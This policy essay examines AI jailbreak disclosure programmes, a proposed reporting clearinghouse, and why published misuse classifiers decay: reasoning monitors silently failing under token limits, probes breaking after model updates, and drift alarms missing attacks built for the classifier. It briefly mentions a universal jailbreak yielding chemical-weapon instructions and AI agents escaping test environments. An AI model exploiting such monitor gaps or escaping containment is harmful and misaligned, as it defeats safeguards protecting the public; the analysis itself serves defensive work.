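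Most other jailbreaks are harder to report, according to *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It* (Barton-Cooper and Gleave, 2026), which found that only OpenAI and Anthropic offered concrete ways to do so. Google DeepMind, Meta and SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) either exclude jailbreaks from their disclosure programmes or have no such programme. In October 2025 Barton-Cooper emailed xAI about a universal jailbreak, with redacted evidence that the model had given instructions for a chemical weapon, and received only an automatic reply. Google says that fixing jailbreaks takes long-term work and that a reporting programme is the wrong tool. Barton-Cooper and Gleave disagree, because some methods can block a whole class of jailbreaks from a few examples.

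Even the existing programmes have strict conditions. For chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks, researchers must be accepted and sign a non-disclosure agreement. Under Anthropic's agreement, they need the company's consent to reveal even jailbreaks it has already fixed. The terms may also prevent researchers from warning another lab that the same technique works on its model. Each lab grades the reports itself, usually by criteria it doesn't publish, and has an interest in rating them as minor. Fear of lawsuits may strengthen that interest, since a record of a known danger could help someone prove negligence.

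Anthropic's cyber programme is more open. Anyone can submit a jailbreak without an NDA, publish it after agreeing the timing with Anthropic, and report it to other affected companies, but they are not paid. Barton-Cooper and Gleave think the two programmes differ more because of outside pressure after the June shutdown than because of any difference in risk. Leaked details of a biological jailbreak could also do more lasting harm, which may be another reason for the difference. That would justify keeping prompts and answers secret, but not stopping researchers from disclosing that a jailbreak existed.

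They want labs to make four changes now:

- limit NDAs to prompts and harmful answers, so that researchers can describe their findings in general terms after a fix or a set period, and can warn governments and other affected labs;
- publish the criteria for grading severity, ideally with an appeal to an independent expert;
- accept reports all year, on both cyber and weapons risks;
- share jailbreak data and fixes with one another regularly.

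In the longer term, they propose an independent clearinghouse. It would receive reports, grade them, notify every affected lab and the relevant government bodies at once, and give the labs time to fix the problem before publication. It would also pay researchers from a fund the labs pay into, and publish how long each lab takes to fix problems. CERT/CC, a coordination centre at the Software Engineering Institute, has done similar work for software flaws since 1988.

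A clearinghouse could also help developers train classifiers without any lab releasing its weights. Barton-Cooper and Gleave suggest it could host shared datasets of jailbreaks for this purpose, which would reach labs with weaker safeguards if they took part. But a collection of working jailbreaks for several companies' models would be an attractive target for thieves. Publishing a jailbreak after a fix is also riskier than publishing an ordinary software flaw after a fix, because retraining a classifier against one technique may not block similar ones. Barton-Cooper and Gleave's proposal reduces this risk by keeping the full prompts confidential.

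The first parts of such a system already exist. In July 2026 researchers from MIT, Stanford and other universities released FLARE-AI, an open-source tool that sends reports of AI flaws into CERT/CC's existing process. The White House launched a federal vulnerability clearinghouse the same month. Axios had expected the clearinghouse to handle reports of jailbreaks, but Moussouris' summary of the launch mentions only coordinating scanning, validation and repairs across open-source software and critical infrastructure. FLARE-AI is at an early stage, and labs don't have to act on the reports it passes along.

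## Who would build and maintain published classifiers, and what they would gain

A jailbreak report is useful only if someone retrains the classifier and gets the new version to the people who rely on it. A lab does both for its private classifiers. Once the weights are public, the publisher and everyone who runs a copy share this work, and both may have little reason to do it.

### The work behind a useful classifier

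The table shows how the work would probably fall for a classifier with open weights.

| Task | What it takes | Who does it |
|---|---|---|
| Writing the policy | Specialists in biology, hacking or another harmful subject | The publisher, though users may adapt it |
| Producing examples | People who can be trusted with hazardous material | The publisher |
| Training and installation | Machine-learning engineers | The publisher trains it, and each user connects it to a product |
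| Running it | Computing power for every request | Each user |
| Retraining | Fresh, labelled samples of real traffic | The publisher, but the users have the traffic |

Developers usually decide what to block by working out who might misuse a model and how, which is called threat modelling. They typically consult specialists in the subject, according to the Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier Mitigations* (2025). The Forum adds that some organisations forecast risks so they can start early, because safeguards vary widely in the time and resources they need.

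The harmful examples are difficult as well as expensive to produce. A realistic request for help with a toxin, paired with a useful answer, is dangerous, so the developer has to restrict who reads it. This means volunteers can't write such examples in a public repository, as they would for most open software.

Installation also takes longer than it should. *A Different Approach to AI Safety* (François, Péran and colleagues, 2025), a report on a meeting of more than 45 AI specialists in San Francisco, found that safety tools often duplicate one another and don't work together, which adds to development time and cost. This mainly affects developers who use open models, because most company-hosted models have some built-in filters.

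The cost of running a classifier depends on its design. Probes add very little cost, but each works with only one model. A classifier that reasons before it answers, such as gpt-oss-safeguard, costs much more to run. A small company might try to save money by limiting the length of this reasoning.

A token limit that is too low can switch the classifier off without anyone noticing. Leong (2026), in *Online Shift Detection and Conformal Adaptation for Deployed Safety Classifiers*, tested three general reasoning models as safety monitors with a limit of 16 tokens. None of them gave a valid score in 100 attempts, because their hidden reasoning reached the limit first. Monitoring software may then read the empty answer as a default score. OpenAI's o3, one of the three models, needed a limit of 46 tokens to give a valid score on half of the harmless prompts, but about 117 to do the same on harmful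 prompts with an attack string. An operator who tested a limit of 80 on ordinary traffic might therefore think it was high enough. The harmful prompts were also longer, so Leong can't say whether o3 needed more tokens because of their content or their length.

### Why an unmaintained classifier decays

A classifier is trained on past examples but used on later requests. *JailbreaksOverTime* (2025) explains that a classifier can become less accurate when ordinary users start asking for different things, or when attackers invent new jailbreaks after developers block the old ones. Its test set contains 3,900 jailbreaks and 19,650 harmless queries, dated between February and December 2023. Most earlier collections had no dates, so researchers couldn't use them to check whether a classifier trained in spring still worked in autumn.

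The operator may not notice the decline, since attackers don't report their successes. As Leong points out, a classifier produces no error message when its accuracy falls. Somebody has to label a sample of recent traffic to find out, and that may happen days or weeks later.

Another problem with probes is that they depend on the internal workings of a model that the lab keeps updating. Sahoo, Jain and colleagues (2026), in *I Can't Believe It's Not Robust*, trained a simple toxicity classifier on embeddings, the lists of numbers with which a language model represents a text. They then added random noise to the embeddings to imitate a model update, without retraining the classifier. Its AUC fell from about 0.85 to 0.50, no better than guessing. But its average confidence fell only from 0.85 to 0.73, and it made 72% of its errors with more than 80% confidence, so an operator who watched only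 the confidence scores would have seen little wrong.

The noise was larger than it sounds. Sahoo and colleagues describe it as a turn of about 1 degree in the direction of the embedding. By their formula, however, they added noise with a standard deviation of 0.02 to each of roughly 900 numbers, in an embedding of length 1. The total length of the noise is then about:

0.02 × √900 = 0.6

That turns the embedding by about 31 degrees. They also acknowledge that real updates may change embeddings in other ways. The experiment is good evidence that a broken probe can appear to work, but it doesn't show how often updates break probes. Their advice to retrain probes with every update is still sensible and matches the Frontier Model Forum's account of how developers treat them.

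A published text classifier such as Shieldstral contains its own language model, so an update to the main model doesn't affect it in this way. It still has to handle new users and new jailbreaks. Its policy can also go out of date, as Anthropic's rule on finding software flaws does whenever other companies' models improve.

Leong tested an automatic warning for this kind of change. The monitor keeps a window of the latest 100 or 200 classifier scores and compares them with a reference set from normal traffic. It calculates the largest gap between the two distributions:

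D = max |F_recent(s) − F_reference(s)|

Here F(s) is the share of scores at or below s. If D passes a set limit, the monitor raises an alarm. The monitor takes little work to run because no one has to label requests.

Across four classifiers and five kinds of change, the monitor raised a valid alarm in 86.8% of tests, after about 40 requests on average with the shorter window. The traffic in these tests switched abruptly from harmless prompts to mostly harmful ones, which made the change easier to detect. In simulations where changed requests arrived at a steady rate, the monitor detected them reliably only if they made up at least 20% of traffic. A method that adds up small differences over time lowered that threshold to 4%.

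Expert misuse is far rarer. In the earlier example of a service with one malicious request in 10,000, requests using a new jailbreak would make up only 0.01% of traffic even if every attacker adopted it on the same day. That is 400 times less than the smallest share that Leong's simulations detected. The monitor also missed 38 of 40 test runs made up of attacks designed for the classifier it monitored, because the successful attacks received the same low scores as harmless requests.

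A score monitor is therefore better at noticing that a company's ordinary users have changed, for example after it opens in a new country. But when Leong mixed several kinds of harmless traffic, false alarms rose from 4.3% of test streams to 23.4%, so each company that downloads a classifier would have to set the alarm for its own traffic. It would also still need people to label samples and find out what had gone wrong.

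### Who has to push the updates

Once the weights are public, the publisher has to retrain the classifier and announce each new version, but can't force users to install it. Many public collections of malware rules go years without an update, even though those rules are much easier to replace than a classifier.

Updating a classifier also creates more work for its users than updating ordinary software does. ROOST, the nonprofit that helped OpenAI release gpt-oss-safeguard, also maintains Osprey, a program that online platforms use to write and run rules against abuse. In *Osprey 1.1.0*, Shen promises that a rule written for version 1.0 will behave the same way after the upgrade. Nobody could promise that about a retrained classifier, because retraining is meant to change some of its verdicts. The new version may also score requests near the boundary differently, so each user has to check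 the threshold again.

Fixing a published classifier's errors requires both its users and its publisher. The users see new attacks and false positives but may have no biologist to label them. The publisher has the specialists and the original training data but can't see the users' traffic. Somebody has to collect failures from many users, remove private information, and send them to the publisher.

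A third party can do some of this work. Meta publishes a tool that compares images with hashes of known abuse. In June 2025 the Tech Coalition handed its support sessions for the tool's users to ROOST, according to ROOST's *Meet Coop V.0*. Since then, the community around the tool has improved the documentation and investigated problems that affect several platforms. A third party could similarly handle installation and false alarms for a misuse classifier, but qualified people would still have to write new biological examples.

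### Whether skilled people are the bottleneck

Joshua Saxe, formerly AI security lead at Meta, has described a shortage of talent in a neighbouring field. He told ChinaTalk, a policy podcast, about a planned observatory that would track how attackers and defenders use AI. Donors were willing to fund its budget of at least $10 million, but he was still looking for someone to run it. That person would need to know both AI and cybersecurity and enjoy building statistical models of things nobody can observe directly, such as how ransomware gangs use AI.

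Saxe was talking about a single leadership post at that observatory, not about classifier teams. The shortage may extend to those teams, since building a misuse classifier takes a similar mix of AI and specialist knowledge. But a lab can divide the work among several people instead of having to find one person with all of that knowledge.

The more direct evidence suggests that engineers are easier to find than subject specialists. HaloGuard shows that a small team can build a classifier from a published method, at least for general moderation. Leong did his study alone, and the main tests took about 120 hours on two Apple computers. Experienced moderation staff may also be looking for work. In Platformer's *An overdue idea for making the internet safer just got the funding*, Casey Newton wrote that platforms had laid off so many safety workers since 2023 that he wondered whether the field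 had passed its peak. These workers know about harassment and fraud, but few of them could judge a disguised request about a pathogen.

Leading labs can pay specialists, but they move staff to whatever is most urgent, as Anthropic did for Fable 5's safeguards in the month before launch. Anthropic may have been unable to hire enough experts, or a month may have been too short to hire anyone.

Something similar may have happened at Meta. Cyrus Nikolaidis, a technical lead there, lists the published classifiers Llama Guard and Prompt Guard among his team's work. By April 2026 he was working on monitoring for Muse Spark, the company's new model. His case shows that the same people are useful for both jobs, but one career isn't enough to show that Meta has neglected its published classifiers.

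Saxe thinks the more immediate problem is that labs haven't put much of the existing research into practice. He told ChinaTalk that there is an "enormous research overhang" in monitoring, sandboxing and other safeguards, and he blames the race between labs, whose staff have been working 60-hour weeks. He said that, in his experience, a safety specialist at such a company can find it "quite hard to get safety stuff into the models". He was discussing AI agents that break out of their test environments more than misuse by customers, and he worked at only one of the labs.

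*What it was like working on LLMs and security at Meta (2022-2026)* (Saxe, 2026) suggests why maintenance in particular could suffer. Saxe writes that Meta measured everything its employees did and used the results to decide promotions, bonuses and dismissals, so people worked to raise their scores on bad metrics. He started a project to apply language models to content moderation, and it grew into a department. When he handed his responsibilities to colleagues, he had nothing to show for several weeks, and his manager began to hint that he might lose his job.

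Saxe doesn't discuss published classifiers, but where performance reviews depend on metrics, an engineer who spent six months fixing such a classifier for outside users would need a number to report. Downloads are easy to count but provide little evidence of whether the classifier stops misuse. Saxe also says that several people he looked up to left Meta for Anthropic, OpenAI and Microsoft. The people who understand a published classifier can likewise leave, even if the company means to support it.

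### What a lab gains and loses

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a classifier costs 10 to build. If the lab keeps it private, it is worth 12 to the lab. If the lab publishes it, it is worth 9 to the lab and a combined 40 to rivals, small developers and the public.

| | Cost | Benefit to the lab | Benefit to others | Lab's net result | Everyone's net result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Private | 10 | 12 | 0 | +2 | +2 |
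| Published | 10 | 9 | 40 | −1 | +39 |

The lab keeps the classifier private, although publishing it would leave the lab and the others better off by a combined 37. The others could pay the lab anything between 3 and 40 to publish, and both sides would gain. But each of them would rather let someone else pay, since anyone can download the weights once they are published.

The lab's benefit falls from 12 to 9 because a good filter helps sell its model, and that advantage would disappear if every model used the same classifier. A customer can see at once that one model answers a legitimate question about vaccines and another refuses. The lab would also have to strengthen its own defences against attackers who had studied the published copy.

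If supporting outside users costs the lab another 2, it needs at least 5 to be as well off as before, and it needs regular payments because the support is ongoing. Support also reduces the overall gain from publication from 37 to 35. If publication helps attackers, the extra harm must be less than 35 for the release to be worthwhile.

Some classifiers would lose money even if the lab kept them private. Suppose one costs 10 but brings the lab only 8, because few customers would notice the difference. A lab that considered only its profits wouldn't build it. Classifiers for rare and extreme risks probably fit this description best, yet Anthropic built one for nuclear weapons, so labs must consider more than the profit from each classifier.

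### Reasons to publish anyway

Reputation is one reason to publish a classifier. François and colleagues say that fear of reputational damage often persuades developers to add safeguards where regulation is still changing. A free classifier could impress customers and governments. But outsiders could also test it and embarrass its publisher, as LatchBio's results embarrassed several companies. They can't run the same test on a private classifier.

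A lab also suffers when a rival has a disaster. Serious failures are so rare that customers have little evidence about which lab is safer. A catastrophe at one lab might therefore put them off AI in general and lead to new restrictions on every lab. Suppose the first lab would lose 100 as a result. If publishing its classifier made a rival's disaster 4 percentage points less likely, its expected loss would fall by 4. Its benefit from publishing would then rise from 9 to 13, which is more than the 12 it gets from secrecy.

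Publishing a classifier brings this benefit only if careless rivals install it, and large rivals that neglect their safeguards may already have the tools they need. A lab also has more reason to share the part of a classifier that catches catastrophic requests than the part that lets legitimate ones through, because the second part attracts customers. The two are hard to separate, because a classifier trained without harmless examples would block far too much.

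A lab benefits from outside testing if it uses a similar classifier itself. Kanwat's method for retraining Shieldstral was in effect free research for Mistral. Osprey has also attracted volunteers, and ten of the 19 contributors Shen thanks for the latest release were new. But they mostly improved ordinary code, which anyone can do without access to dangerous material.

Saxe expects market pressure to make models safe enough to sell, because no company wants a coding agent that occasionally hacks somebody else. He thinks any further safety will have to come from regulation. Market pressure is probably weaker for misuse, because a faulty agent directly harms the business that bought it, while the victims of criminal misuse are usually not the lab's customers.

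### What ROOST has built

ROOST is the closest thing to an organisation that maintains published safety tools for everyone. Google, OpenAI, Roblox and Discord founded it in 2025, and it began with $28 million, according to ROOST's *Coop for Kyodo*. At the launch, the social network Bluesky said that matching the safety measures of established companies takes "hundreds of tools and millions of dollars", ROOST reported.

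Neither of ROOST's two main products is a classifier. One of them, Osprey, which Discord developed and donated, helps platforms detect abuse with their own rules and investigate it. *How Bluesky Transformed their Safety Operations with Osprey*, published by ROOST, reports that Bluesky runs more than 45 million events a day through it, leading to over 100,000 enforcement actions. According to a ROOST presentation, Discord processes far more events, and Matrix.org, which develops an open messaging network, has also begun to use Osprey.

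The other product, Coop, sends flagged content to human reviewers and files reports of child abuse with the US reporting centre. ROOST bought the underlying technology from a company called Cove and released version 1.0 in 2026. ROOST lists three users: the messaging platform Kyodo, the software company Notion, and Musubi, which makes moderation tools. ROOST's *Coop 1.0* reports that an adopter with tens of millions of users estimates it cut its yearly spending on safety tools by about 95%, but ROOST doesn't name the company or explain the calculation.

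ROOST has done less on classifiers. It worked with OpenAI on gpt-oss-safeguard and runs a "model community" that promotes classifiers from other organisations, including Mistral's Shieldstral, Roblox's safety models and Musubi's PolicyLM. The community helps small companies find and compare classifiers, but each classifier's developer still has to decide whether to retrain it.

François (2025) says in *ROOST in Review* that ROOST has revived important projects that others had abandoned, so it may be willing to take over a neglected classifier. But she says some of the most urgently needed tools, especially for child safety, remain unavailable. ROOST reports "repeated pleas" from users for an openly licensed classifier that detects new child abuse images, but it did not include one in its list of tools it was building.

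That gap could also occur in biology. Most people can't legally possess child abuse images, so a developer can't collect training data in the open, and ROOST's openness doesn't help. Examples about weapons are similarly hard to collect openly. ROOST's announcements up to November 2026 are mostly about child safety and the moderation of online platforms, where its founders all have an interest in sharing the work.

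Discord's reason for donating Osprey also applies less well to AI labs. *ROOST Announces Coop and Osprey*, from Columbia's Institute of Global Politics, quotes the company as saying that safety tools "shouldn't be a competitive advantage". Discord's users don't choose it for its rules engine, so it loses little if another platform has the same one. A lab's customers notice when a classifier blocks them, so a lab with a better classifier could lose an advantage by publishing it.

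### Public money, joint teams and legal duties

A government could pay the lab for what it loses by publishing. In the example, a grant of 5 would produce 37 of extra benefit, minus the cost of support and any added harm. The government should pay in yearly instalments and only after the classifier passes a new test, because a single payment on release would reward a lab even if it then abandoned the classifier.

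Money alone may not be enough if Saxe's difficulty in finding one qualified person is typical. If an engineer costs $400,000 a year, employing 14 for five years would use all of ROOST's initial funding. A government could contribute experts instead, as the NNSA did for Anthropic's nuclear classifier. It already employs people who are allowed to handle dangerous information, and it could check examples that no nonprofit should keep. The disadvantage is that the government would then influence what the classifier blocks.

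Labs could also form a joint team. If eight companies each gained 5 from a shared classifier that cost 10, they could split the cost and pay 1.25 each. Any one of them would still do better by letting the other seven pay. The group could prevent this by giving the weights only to members, through a body such as the Frontier Model Forum, but then the small developers who most need help would get nothing. ROOST's founders did pay for tools that outsiders use for free, which suggests that companies will tolerate some free riding when the tools don't affect their main business.

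Legal duties could increase demand for classifiers. François and colleagues note that the EU AI Act, rules on child abuse material and copyright law can already require developers to control their systems' inputs and outputs. A company without such a duty can stop using classifiers. For example, Meta decided to switch off automated systems that had identified harassment, misinformation and other harms, according to Newton's Platformer article.

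But a legal mandate "doesn't write the code", as ROOST puts it. If the law merely required developers to run a classifier, a company could comply with one that misses three-quarters of biological threats. A law that set a minimum score on a private test would be harder to satisfy with an ineffective classifier. It could also require companies to install security updates within a fixed time, which would give each company using the classifier a reason to help maintain it.

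Requiring developers to have a good classifier wouldn't necessarily lead a lab to publish its own, because the lab could charge them for a hosted one. If it earned 5 in fees, it would get up to 17 by keeping the weights private, compared with 9 by publishing them, so the law would have made secrecy more profitable. Requiring publishers to support their classifiers for several years could also discourage publication, because a lab can avoid the duty by publishing nothing. A government that specifically wanted open weights would do better to pay for the support or make publication a condition of a grant.
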